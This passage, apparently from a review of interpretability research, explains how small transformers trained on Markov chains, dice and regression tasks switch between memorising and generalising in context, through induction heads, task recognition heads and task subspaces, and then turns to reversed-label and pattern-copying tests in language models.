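The middle row describes transience. The upper boundary is an extrapolation. The same four phases appeared in many variants of the network and the data, but a network with a single layer never reached either of the pair phases.

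### What the attention heads attend to

Attention readouts gave the first evidence that the phases use different mechanisms. One readout measures how many positions a head effectively attends to:

effective number = exp(−Σ aᵢ log aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the attention on position i. A head that divides its attention equally among four positions scores 4. Two other readouts measure how much the first layer attends to the preceding state, and how much the second layer attends to states that came directly after earlier occurrences of the current state, as an induction head does.

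| Phase | First layer's attention | Second layer's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Both single-state phases | Spread over the sequence | No induction pattern |
| Pair generalising | On the preceding state | On states that followed the current state earlier |
| Pair memorising | On the preceding state | Spread over the sequence |

The readouts clearly separate the two pair phases but not the two single-state phases. They also can't show which parts of the network use the information the heads gather.

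### Ablating one connection at a time

To find out, Gibson and colleagues drew the network as a graph in which each part can pass information to every later part. The graph has 15 connections, or 23 when the attention heads are split into finer operations. They ablated one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carried with the average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the forecasts changed. The connections with the largest effects formed a draft of each circuit.

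They then ablated all the other connections at once and tried adding or removing single connections. This test is stricter because it can also reveal connections that have a backup. It corrected three of the four draft circuits by one or two connections. In the final circuits, removing any connection made the forecasts worse, and adding another did little to improve them.

In both single-state circuits, the first attention head averages over the whole sequence to get the frequency of each state. In the generalising circuit, the first feedforward layer turns these frequencies directly into a forecast and barely uses the current state. In the memorising circuit, both feedforward layers combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve a stored transition table. Tracing therefore separated two phases that looked alike in the attention readouts.

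The generalising circuits came from a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorising circuits from one trained on 32. With 64 or 128 chains, the pair memorising circuit needed many more connections to recover the network's performance. Gibson and colleagues associate the extra connections with networks above the first threshold, but 64 chains is below it. The simple circuit therefore describes memorising well at low diversity, but only in outline at higher diversity.

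### The statistical induction head

In the pair generalising phase, the network uses a statistical induction head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) had described this circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward layers.

At the end of the sequence A B C A B A, the second layer attends to the two positions that directly follow an earlier A. Both hold B, so their average is entirely B. A feedforward layer can then turn this into the probabilities of the pair generalising predictor, which account for the small number of observations. The procedure doesn't depend on any particular training chain, so it works equally well on new ones.

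Edelman and colleagues mostly used chains with two or three states and drew a new chain for every training sequence. Their two-layer networks first gave every state the same probability, then spent a long time predicting from the frequencies of single states, and then switched rapidly to using the frequencies of pairs. By the end of training, both layers had the attention patterns of an induction head. A one-layer network never made this switch. When the next state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer learned to count triples in a further stage.

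These networks had no fixed set of chains to memorise. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the study assumed unlimited data and did not examine what happens when the distribution of chains changes. The study could therefore show how a transformer generalises on this task, but not whether a memorising network would use the same circuit.

In the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, most of the information that the second attention head matches and copies passes through the first feedforward layer. A textbook induction head doesn't need that layer, but the essential steps are the same. The matching can also be less exact than in this example. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) argues that an induction head with soft matching acts as a smoothed estimator that also uses partial matches.

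### The task recognition head

The pair memorising phase uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It has three stages:

1. The first attention head and feedforward layer turn each pair of neighbouring states into a code.
2. The second attention head averages these codes over the whole sequence.
3. The second feedforward layer combines the average with the current state and produces the forecast from a stored transition table.

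In symbols,

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the prompt

forecast = ψ(current state, φ)

where λ is the encoder and ψ is the decoder. The average φ is a task vector, an internal signal that stands for the chain. It is not the chain's transition table, which is the task parameter.

For the two cyclic chains, a task vector needs only one number to choose between the two stored tables. Suppose λ gives +1 to the pairs AB, BC and CA, −1 to the reverse pairs and 0 to repeated states. Over a long sequence, the average of λ is about +0.7 for the first chain and −0.7 for the second. For A B C A B A, the average is (4 − 1)/5 = +0.6, so the decoder selects the first chain's table and predicts that B comes next with a probability of about 0.8.

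The same number does not help with a new chain that strictly alternates between A and B. Half its steps count as +1 and half as −1, so the average is zero. The decoder cannot choose between the stored tables, so after an A it gives B and C the same probability, 0.45. A statistical induction head would predict B, because B had followed A every time.

The encoder also explains why feedforward layers matter. An attention head can only add the codes for the two states in a pair. If that sum were the pair's code, the average of these codes would depend only on how often each state occurs, and both cyclic chains would get the same task vector. The first feedforward layer therefore has to give the pair AB its own code.

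Memorising and generalising therefore use different circuits in this network, although the two pair circuits share some parts. Both attend to the preceding state in the first layer and pass the pairs through the first feedforward layer, but they use the pairs differently in the second layer. The shared parts are different in the attention-only network that learned to label handwritten characters, where copying and memorising shared the second layer and the change between them happened in the first.

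### What the task vector contains

The ablations show that the memorising network depends on the output of its second attention head. Gibson and colleagues ran several more tests to find out whether that output identifies a stored chain.

The most direct test was patching. They took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from one chain, saved the second attention head's output at every position, and copied those outputs into a run on a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the first chain's transition table to the current state of the second sequence. In the example with two cyclic chains, a network reading a sequence from the second chain, where A usually leads to C, would forecast B after A. The network's forecasts followed the copied outputs even though the second sequence still contained all the evidence about its own chain.

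Patching the output of the first attention head had a similar effect in the single-state memorising phase. The experiment also worked with 64 chains, where the traced circuit was incomplete. The evidence for the task vector is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact connections around it.

A second test estimated the mutual information between the task vector and the chain, which is how many bits of information the vector contains about which chain produced the sequence. The maximum is the number of bits needed to identify the chain, which for 32 chains is log₂ 32 = 5. During training, the estimate rose towards this maximum, and plots of the task vectors changed from overlapping clouds to a separate cluster for each chain. The estimate assumes that vectors from the same chain have a Gaussian distribution. For the network with 64 chains, the estimate fell late in training, probably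 because of the method, and Gibson and colleagues left that network out.

High mutual information doesn't settle what the vector encodes. It might hold the probability of each training chain, or it might hold the transition frequencies in the prompt, from which the decoder could work out the chain. To distinguish these, the researchers trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from the task vectors. They scored each decoder by

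(its loss − best loss)/(mismatched loss − best loss)

The best loss came from vectors built to hold that kind of information, and the mismatched loss came from vectors built to hold the other kind. A score below 1 means the network's vectors hold more of the information than one would expect as a by-product.

The score for transition frequencies was above 1 in every network tested. The score for chain identity was below 1 when K was small enough for the network's width. In those networks, the task vector therefore represents which training chain is likely, rather than a summary of the prompt that could be used to estimate any chain. At larger K, neither score fell below 1, so the test doesn't establish what the task vectors represent.

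### Why the induction head forms suddenly

The thresholds depend partly on how quickly each circuit forms. The induction head needs two attention patterns, and neither helps much without the other, so we might expect a network to stay stuck with single-state predictions.

Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer in which two numbers do most of the work. The number δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding state, and β sets how strongly the second layer looks for matches. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow approximately as

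dβ/dt = I × H/(3N)

dδ/dt = F/(3N)

N is the sequence length and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which grows roughly like log N. I and F are positive constants that come from two weak correlations in the data.

F arises because a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Giving extra attention to the preceding state therefore improves even a forecast based on single states. For ten states, F is 9/110, or about 0.08. I arises from the first layer's running average. If B often follows A, that average contains slightly more A than usual at earlier occurrences of B, so a search for positions associated with A finds B slightly more often than chance. Both effects push the network towards the induction head before the head is useful. Once δ and β reach about 1, the softmax makes the loss fall steeply, so the change looks sudden.

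The theory predicts that the time until the change is proportional to N/log N when the network trains on only the last state of each sequence, and to N/(log N)² when it trains on every state. It also predicts that without the first correlation, δ grows with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion. The researchers observed this when they removed the correlation by resampling the second-to-last state.

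The timing formulas do not fully apply to the main network, which used rotary position encoding and the AdamW optimiser. They held in a less simplified transformer with plain gradient descent and a simpler method of encoding position. They failed with rotary encoding, and AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates, could remove the effect of sequence length. The theory is better at explaining why an induction head can form, and why it forms abruptly, than at predicting when it will form.

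Edelman and colleagues also found that their networks learned pair statistics much faster when the frequencies of single states contained no useful information. They suggest that the simpler solution delays the better one. In Gibson and colleagues' theory, however, the main early push on δ comes from a part of the network that produces only single-state forecasts. Single-state forecasts may therefore help the induction head start forming but slow its completion, though nobody has tested both effects in one experiment.

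### The first threshold is a race

In the main network, the induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains (K) above the first threshold, while memorising takes longer as K grows. Gibson and colleagues argue that this threshold is the K at which the induction head forms just before the network memorises. At this point, the induction head competes with the cruder, single-state memorising circuit.

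A network counted as generalising if its second layer's induction readout exceeded 0.45 within 10,000 training steps. The threshold for generalising was about 94 chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some formed an induction head early, and the others had still not formed one after 50,000 steps.

A small early lead can decide the outcome if the network weights the two circuits by how well they are doing:

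forecast = θ × forecast of circuit 1 + (1 − θ) × forecast of circuit 2

Training raises θ whenever circuit 1 gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit 2 does. A higher θ also directs more of the training signal to circuit 1 and less to circuit 2. The circuit that is ahead therefore gains weight and learns faster, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the speed of one circuit at a time. First, they reduced the training signal for attention to the preceding state to a tenth, without otherwise changing the network's calculations. The induction head formed more slowly, and the threshold roughly doubled. Second, they gave the second feedforward layer a learned code for the true chain. The network then memorised faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. In separate checks, each intervention changed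 the speed of its intended circuit and had little effect on the other.

The first intervention is the cleaner evidence against a limit on capacity, because it changed only the network's learning speed and not its number of weights. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorising, but it also removes the need to identify the chain. Both results agree with Nguyen and Reddy, who had explained the threshold in their classification network by a similar race.

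### The second threshold is a limit on storage

Above the first threshold, the network generalises and then slowly begins to memorise. Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the appearance of the induction head and the point at which the training loss fell below that of the pair generalising predictor, which is possible only with some memorising. The time grew with K approximately as

time ∝ 1/(7,000 − K)²

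By this formula, a network trained on 4,000 chains takes four times as long as one trained on 1,000, and one trained on 6,400 takes 100 times as long. The time becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains.

A second estimate came from counting the chains each network had memorised, meaning those on which it clearly did better than the pair generalising predictor. With more than about 256 training chains, networks memorised only some of them, and the share fell as K grew. Extending this trend to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both extrapolate beyond the measurements, so the true threshold could be different.

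A rough count shows why the network might run out of storage. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, nine for each of ten states, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network has only about 91,000 weights. Even 1,024 chains have about as many free probabilities as the network has weights, so it could store their transition tables only approximately.

Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the task recognition head to find out which part of it sets the limit. They gave the encoder direct access to neighbouring pairs, averaged its codes, and passed the average and the current state to the decoder. This network cannot form an induction head. They then measured how many chains it could be trained on before it stopped doing better than the pair generalising predictor.

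Adding a hidden layer to the encoder made almost no difference to the limit, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it by a factor of about ten. The limit also rose roughly exponentially with the width of the task vector, up to a width of about 100. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right transition table after identifying the chain. The minimal network matches the full transformer only qualitatively, because it needed two hidden layers in its decoder to reach limits in the thousands, while the full transformer has one.

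### How the two thresholds fit earlier accounts

Researchers had explained the diversity threshold either by learning speed or by a limit on what the network can represent. With two thresholds, both explanations can be right. Nguyen and Reddy asked whether a general mechanism ever forms, which depends on how fast the network learns it compared with how fast it memorises the training tasks. Lu and colleagues' theory of linear attention doesn't involve competing learning speeds, and places the change at a fixed ratio of tasks to dimensions. Gibson and colleagues treat that result as a capacity constraint, but the parallel is loose because linear attention has no memorising circuit that could reach capacity.

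In the regression experiments, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured probably resembles the second threshold more than the first, because it concerns whether generalising lasts as training continues. Carroll and colleagues left open whether limited capacity or short training kept their networks generalising. If the time needed to memorise grows without bound as the number of tasks approaches the second threshold, the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart just below it.

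A second threshold is also compatible with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion that transience is inevitable as data grow, because they made an exception for networks of limited size. The threshold does conflict with the stronger claim that every network will memorise if it trains for long enough. The evidence for it comes from one task and one small architecture, and its value of 7,000 has no significance for other networks.

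### A task recognition head can also generalise

In the results so far, generalising has gone with induction heads and memorising with task recognition heads, but the minimal network can generalise without an induction head. When Gibson and colleagues trained it on a very large number of chains and made its task vector at least about 100 numbers wide, it came close to the pair generalising predictor on new chains.

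The width of 100 equals the number of possible pairs of ten states. In the three-state example, a task vector with nine numbers could give each of the nine pairs its own entry. The average would then list the pair frequencies, two-fifths for AB and one-fifth each for BC, CA and BA. From these, the decoder could calculate what usually follows A in any chain, including a new one. The three stages are the same as before, but the task vector now describes the prompt instead of pointing to a stored table.

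With few training chains, even the networks with wide task vectors learned to identify the chains and generalised poorly. The full transformer behaved similarly when the researchers forced its second attention layer to spread attention evenly, which prevented an induction head from forming. All four phases returned once the residual stream was about 100 numbers wide.

Generalising with an induction head takes much less room than generalising with a full list of pairs. An induction head needs room for about three separate codes for a state, or about 30 numbers for ten states, while the list needs 100. With 100 states, the figures are 300 and 10,000. This may be why the main network, which has a width of 64, generalised with an induction head.

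So the type of circuit alone doesn't show whether a network is memorising. This matters for larger models, where researchers have found task vectors but know less about the circuits that produce them. Gibson and colleagues write that nobody has yet found such a circuit in a language model. However, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one for few-shot prompts, in which some attention heads write information at the labels and others read it when the model answers. A circuit that collects evidence into a task vector could be selecting a known task or estimating a new one. To tell which, researchers would need to test the model on unseen tasks or decode whether the vector holds a task's identity or the statistics of the prompt.

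## Can both modes exist in one model, and be told apart there?

The networks that Gibson and colleagues traced nearly always behaved like one ideal predictor at a time. A network might instead use both modes, retrieving a stored task when the prompt fits one and estimating the task when none fits. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on data that should encourage this division, then looked for the two modes in different directions of the networks' internal vectors.

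### Three common tasks and many rare ones

The experiments used three families of task. In the first, each task is a loaded six-sided die and the network predicts the next roll. The other two are linear regression in six dimensions and Markov chains with six states. The dice and Markov networks have six layers, the regression network has 16, and all have a 128-dimensional residual stream.

Three major tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the remaining 10%. With 1,024 minor tasks, each major task occurs about 3,000 times as often as each minor one. A dice network trained on 3.8 million sequences then gets more than a million from each major die but only about 375 from each minor die.

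As in other experiments, greater task diversity moved the networks' predictions from those of the memorising predictor towards those of the generalising one, and this shift happened earlier in training when there were more rare tasks. In this experiment, however, three tasks are so common that memorising them remains useful no matter how many rare tasks there are.

### A hidden state as a mixture of tasks

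To find out how a network represents the major tasks, Yan and colleagues took its hidden state, the vector in the residual stream at a given layer and position. They averaged it over many sequences from one task, at late positions where the prompt has made the task clear, and subtracted the average over all the major tasks:

θₖ = average hidden state on task k − average hidden state on all major tasks

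The result, θₖ, is the task vector for task k. The subtraction makes the three task vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane, the task subspace, where they form the corners of a triangle.

The hypothesis is that a hidden state on a major task has the form

h ≈ μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average hidden state at that position, ν depends only on the current token, and the weights βₖ are positive and add up to 1. In its strongest version, βₖ equals the probability of task k given the prompt, which is the quantity the memorising predictor calculates.

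Suppose the major tasks were three coins that land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the probabilities that each coin produced the flips are about 0.00, 0.37 and 0.63. The hidden state should then lie almost on the triangle's edge between the fair coin and the 0.8 coin, 63% of the way to the 0.8 coin. Further flips of the 0.8 coin should move it into that corner.

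According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), Shai and colleagues had earlier found a similar geometry in how transformers trained on a hidden Markov model represent their beliefs about its current state. With three states, these beliefs form a triangle. Unlike a task, which stays the same for the whole prompt, the hidden state changes from token to token.

In networks trained on only the three major tasks, the middle layers matched the hypothesis well. By the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the hidden states. The weights also closely tracked the true probabilities as evidence accumulated. In the Markov network, Yan and colleagues also tested the match without task labels, by having a clustering program find three groups of hidden states and using the groups' centres as task vectors. The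 task with the largest weight was still the most probable one at essentially every position they checked, compared with 72% of positions for random vectors of the same length.

The sum fits less well in the last layers of the Markov and regression networks, where the hidden state increasingly represents the next-token prediction. In that prediction, the task and the current token are no longer separate. The findings therefore apply to the middle layers.

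A mixture of this kind contains enough information to produce the memorising predictor's forecast. Yan and colleagues proved this by constructing two extra layers that do the conversion. The main step uses one unit for each pair of a task k and a token a:

output = max(0, βₖ + match − 1)

where match is 1 if the current token is a and 0 otherwise. The unit passes on the weight βₖ when the token matches and gives zero when it doesn't. Multiplying each output by that task's stored forecast and adding the results gives the memorising predictor's weighted average. Three chains with six states need 18 such units.

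The construction also needs at least one dimension of the residual stream for every task and every token. These networks have 128 dimensions, so it could handle the three major tasks but not 1,024 minor ones. The proof also does not show that trained networks use the construction.

### Steering the mixture

A match between weights and probabilities is only a correlation, so Yan and colleagues tested for a causal link. At each position, they replaced the part of the hidden state in the task subspace with a randomly chosen mixture of the three task vectors and left the rest unchanged. If the later layers use the mixture, the network should predict as if the mixture's weights were its task probabilities.

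The forecasts moved towards the chosen mixture. Their average divergence from it fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains, and the error in regression fell from 2.8 to 1.1. In the Markov network, swapping the labels of the three corners or rotating the triangle within its plane left the divergence at 0.14 to 0.20. The later layers therefore depend on where the corners are, not just on the plane that contains them.

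The forecasts followed the target across the whole triangle. A rule that picked only the most likely task would be accurate near the corners and wrong in the middle, so these networks average over tasks, as the memorising predictor does. The task recognition head that Gibson and colleagues traced is one circuit that could supply such a signal, although the steering test doesn't depend on which circuit does.

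### Why unseen tasks need more room

An unseen task could in principle use the same plane, as a new mixture of the three major tasks. But a plane has only two dimensions, and a six-sided die has five free probabilities.

Suppose a network had to represent every possible die as a point in the plane. Halving the spacing between dice gives about 2⁵ = 32 times as many dice, but halving the spacing between points makes room for only 2² = 4 times as many. As the spacing shrinks, dice that need different forecasts end up very close together in the plane. The later layers could separate them only by turning tiny differences in the hidden state into large differences in the forecast. If the layers are too smooth to do that, the network has to represent the dice in more than two dimensions.

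Yan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. If the family has d₀ dimensions and the task subspace has k, some hidden states must lie at least this far from the subspace:

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

Here δ is the error of the forecasts, L is the largest factor by which the later layers magnify a difference, and c and C are constants. By a rough calculation from the paper's definitions of c and C, this simple bound is above zero only when d₀/k exceeds about 3.2. For a die with three major tasks, d₀/k is 2.5, which is too low. A sharper inequality in the same proof does apply to the die if the forecasts are accurate enough.

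The theorem shows that the network has to leave the plane, but not in which direction. To find out, the researchers measured how much of the hidden state on unseen tasks lies in that plane, the task subspace. The share stayed high throughout training when there were few minor tasks, but when there were many it started high and fell towards zero, which means the hidden states had become nearly orthogonal to the plane.

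### Disabling one mode at a time

If retrieval uses the task subspace and generalisation uses other directions, an intervention should be able to damage either one without damaging the other. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. It rules out the explanation that one kind of task is simply more fragile, because each kind still works after an intervention that disrupts the other.

Yan and colleagues first suppressed the task subspace, then searched for other directions whose suppression most reduced performance on minor tasks, which are too rare to memorise and so resemble unseen ones. They searched only directions orthogonal to the task subspace and to most of the directions that encode the current token, and they used no data from major tasks. They found six directions for dice and Markov chains and two for regression. These directions form what can be called the context subspace.

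The researchers measured the damage as a share of the in-context gain, which is how much the prompt had lowered the network's loss:

share erased = (loss after suppression − loss before)/in-context gain

If a prompt lowers the loss from 1.8 to 1.5, an intervention that raises it back to 1.65 erases half of the 0.3 gain. The table gives averages over middle layers.

| Task family | Task subspace suppressed: major tasks | Task subspace suppressed: unseen tasks | Context subspace suppressed: major tasks | Context subspace suppressed: unseen tasks |
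|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions erased only 2 to 3%.

A share can exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the whole signal. For dice, they subtracted 1.5 times the part of the hidden state in the task subspace, which leaves −0.5 times the original. A hidden state that pointed to the correct die now points away from it, and the network forecasts worse than it would without any context. The factor was 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains, and they treated the context subspace similarly. The exaggeration makes it easy to see which forecasts depend on a subspace, but the percentages overstate the effect of ordinary ablation.

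The pattern is also more reliable than the exact figures. Yan and colleagues report that suppressing the context subspace in the regression network erased roughly 130 to 175% of the gain on unseen tasks at each of layers 9 to 12. Those figures are inconsistent with an average of 85% over the same layers. They repeated the dice and Markov experiments with three new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance. Suppressing the task subspace then erased 177% and 130% of the gain on major tasks, and the double dissociation appeared with every seed.

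The separation between the two modes disappears at the last layer, where suppressing the context subspace harms major tasks too. Both modes have to predict the next token, so at some point they must use the same directions.

### Whether the right angle is learned

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two small subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The search for the context subspace also excluded the task subspace from the start, so it could not have found an overlap.

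To address both problems, Yan and colleagues searched the Markov network again without that restriction, looking for the two directions that mattered most for the loss on unseen tasks. They measured what fraction of these directions lay in the task subspace. For a random plane, the expected fraction is 2/128, or about 0.016.

In layers 2 to 5, counting from 0, the fraction was between 0.004 and 0.025, no different from chance. Early in training, it had been between 0.08 and 0.14 in the middle layer the researchers tracked, or five to nine times the chance level. It fell to chance while the network was learning to generalise. If the right angle came from the network's random starting weights, the overlap would have been at chance from the beginning. The researchers suggest that any signal about an unseen task inside the plane would disturb the forecasts for major tasks, so training pushes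 it out, but they have not proved this.

The separation is incomplete, because hidden states on unseen chains still had a component in the task subspace, and that component reflected the transition frequencies in the prompt. The network apparently represents which major tasks an unseen task resembles, even though its prediction depends mainly on other directions.

Linear probes alone would have been misleading here. In the first four layers, the directions that best let a probe read the prompt's transition frequencies lay mostly inside the task subspace, but from layer 2 onwards the directions that mattered for the forecast lay outside it.

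### What the context subspace contains

The generalising predictor needs only a summary of the prompt: how often each face has come up, how often each state has followed the current one, or the ridge regression estimate. Yan and colleagues tested whether these summaries could predict the signal in the context subspace.

For dice, the face frequencies explained 35% of the signal in the first layer and 88% in the last, while the current roll became less important. For Markov chains, simple counts explained almost nothing in the first three layers. By the last layer, how often each state had followed the current one explained about 75%. In the dice network, suppressing only the part of the context subspace that such statistics explain did nearly as much damage as suppressing the whole subspace, but in the early layers of the Markov network it did much less.

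The regression network's result was less expected, because its context subspace contained almost no trace of the estimated weights ŵ. The subspace did contain the prediction those weights give for the current input, ŵ·x, which explained up to 83% of the signal. The network may calculate ŵ elsewhere, or it may reach the prediction without explicitly estimating the weights.

These measurements describe what the context subspace contains but not how the network computes it. Yan and colleagues did not trace the attention heads that write to it, and they acknowledge that the subspace is not a mechanism for generalisation. In the Markov network, a statistical induction head would be a natural candidate for computing it. Such a head would be less useful for dice, where the current roll does not affect the next and a plain average over the prompt is enough.

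### Data per task or capacity

Because the minor tasks always share 10% of the training data, adding more of them leaves less data for each. The networks could therefore have begun to generalise because they had too little data to memorise each minor task, or too little capacity to memorise them all. Yan and colleagues separated these explanations by adding minor tasks while keeping the data for each one constant. The change to generalising then disappeared over the range they could test. By contrast, widening the residual stream from 32 to 512 numbers only delayed the change.

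Data per task is therefore the better explanation in these experiments, which fits the accounts that explain the diversity threshold as a race between memorising and generalising. The result does not contradict the storage limit that Gibson and colleagues estimated, because these networks were probably far from reaching such a limit. A thousand six-state chains have about 31,000 free probabilities, and the Markov network has more than a million weights.

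Longer training favoured memorising, as in studies of transience. Networks trained on eight-state chains for 100,000 steps needed about 2.3 times as many minor tasks to generalise as networks trained for 30,000 steps.

They also varied how many earlier states determine the next one. After 100,000 steps, the change came at about 360 minor tasks with one earlier state, 70 with two and 10 with three. Their theorem predicts this decrease, since chains with a longer memory have many more free probabilities and should leave the task subspace sooner. The race account predicts it too, because a transition table with 512 rows takes more data to memorise than one with eight.

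### When a task has no stable vector

Averaging hidden states to get a task vector makes sense only if the hidden state late in a prompt settles into a value that depends on the task and the last few tokens. This condition held for chains in which up to ten earlier states determine the next one, provided the analysis took that many tokens into account, but it did not hold for a language of brackets.

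In that experiment, each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, known as a Dyck word. The brackets appear in order but at random positions among unrelated tokens. The full sequence of brackets so far explained all but 2 to 4% of the variation in the hidden states, whereas the number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the prompt, left 58 to 84% unexplained. A probe on the last layer could tell apart all 35 possible sequences of the first seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy.

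Keeping the whole sequence helps the network distinguish openings such as `(` and `(()`, which both leave one bracket open but belong to different strings and may continue differently. Averaging over a whole prompt would blur these distinctions, so the resulting vector would not represent the task properly. Many researchers extract task vectors from language models by averaging without checking whether it preserves the distinctions the task depends on, and nobody knows for which natural tasks it does.

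### Twelve language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating into French, giving an antonym or naming a country's capital, and averaged hidden states to get a task vector for each task. For comparison, they created unnatural variants. Some required changing the input word, such as writing "run" as "runrun", and others required the usual answer spelled backwards or with digits in place of letters.

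On the ordinary tasks, the hidden state moved towards the correct task vector as examples accumulated. The researchers tried to use the largest weight to identify which of five tasks the prompt contained. This was about as accurate as guessing after one example, right at least 97% of the time after four, and always right after 20.

The unnatural variants were mostly outside the task subspace. In 11 of the models, the subspace explained 51 to 67% of the variation on ordinary tasks but at most 12% on the variants. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where it explained 70% and 41%, but it also explained 38% of the variation on ordinary prose with no task. That model had the highest typical accuracy on the word tasks, so good in-context learning evidently does not require a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

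How clearly a model separates one task from another may matter more. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that this separation predicts how well models learn in context, in tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The comparison with unnatural variants is much weaker evidence than the double dissociation. The model's training data may have included tasks such as doubling a word or copying its first letter. The task subspace also covers only 12 of the many tasks a language model can do, and another familiar task might lie outside it too. A low score shows only that the prompt does not resemble one of those 12 tasks, not that the model is learning something new.

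Shapes in a model's internal vectors can mislead in other ways too. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that several internal features can together form a triangle just because each covers a different range of one variable, even if the model represents no mixture. Its search of language models found only one candidate that passed both a predictive and a causal test.

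Yan and colleagues did not intervene in the language models, and they describe this part of their evidence as observational. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides causal evidence for a related distinction, between attention heads that recognise a task and heads that learn its mapping. When the letters of the example texts were scrambled so that the model could not learn the mapping, ablating the learning heads had almost no effect, but ablating the recognition heads still had one. However, recognition in this paper means restricting answers to the labels in the prompt. The recognition heads could do this for a new task as well as a familiar one, so the result does not confirm that retrieval and generalisation occupy separate subspaces.

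### Personas as tasks

In a last experiment, the task was to continue speaking as a particular character. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements from one of three personas, psychopathic, interested in science or agreeable, and took the hidden state at the point where the prompt asks for another statement. They fitted this state as a mixture of three persona vectors and read the weights as the model's beliefs. For lists of psychopathic statements, the weights were:

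| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Interested in science | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Agreeable | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In a version with yes-or-no questions, the weights also correlated strongly with the model's answers, at 0.92.

The weights move in the right direction but far too slowly to be Bayesian probabilities. After four statements, the odds favour the psychopathic persona over the agreeable one by about 2 to 1. Sixteen times as much evidence of the same strength should raise the odds to 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, but after 64 statements they are below 5 to 1. The final value near 1 is also partly a result of the method, because the persona vectors come from prompts with 128 statements.

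Another test mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in lists of 32. The weight on the psychopathic persona rose almost in proportion to its share of the list, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence of graded beliefs. But a predictor that assumed a single speaker would put nearly all its weight on the psychopathic persona once three-quarters of the statements were psychopathic. A weight that follows the proportions looks more like a running summary of the prompt, which a model could also build for a character it had not seen in training.

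## Do language models learn tasks that contradict or exceed their training?

Since nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data, researchers write prompts for which retrieving a known task and learning a new one would give different answers. Some prompts contradict what the model learned in training, for example by labelling positive film reviews "negative". Others use rules so arbitrary or so recent that the training data are unlikely to contain them.

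A model that has to answer at once must work out the task in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out its reasoning first, it can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Success with written reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model could learn the same task in a single pass.

### Reversed labels

The random labels that Min and colleagues gave models contained no rule to learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels instead, which creates a consistent rule that contradicts training. They used 32 examples per prompt on six two-way classification tasks and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that relies on its training scores well above 50%, and one that follows the examples scores well below.

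OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples in its prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were reversed. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%, so it followed the reversed examples most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance.

Models that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell below chance either. Yet they did better than the original models when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had made them better at learning new labels but less likely to go against the usual meanings of familiar ones, so a model that ignores reversed labels may still be able to learn from examples.

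The test shows that examples can override an association from training, but the model may already have learned the underlying distinction during training. The same is true of Pan and colleagues' tests with arbitrary symbols.

### Copying a pattern or doing the task

The 2023 experiments used finished models, and their main conclusion was that the ability to override training appears with scale. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models at many points during training and found that the ability comes and goes. It studied OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion, because the developers of both release their training data and intermediate checkpoints.

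One of their tests, which they call "answer+1", uses prompts like this:

8 − 7 = 1

1 + 1 = 2

192 − 189 = 3

68 − 60 = ?

The answers so far count upwards, so a model that continues the pattern gives 4, and one that does the arithmetic gives 8. The full test has 32 examples before the question. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and scores on common benchmarks remained stable.

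The other tests also set a tempting answer against the correct one:

| Test | Prompt | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
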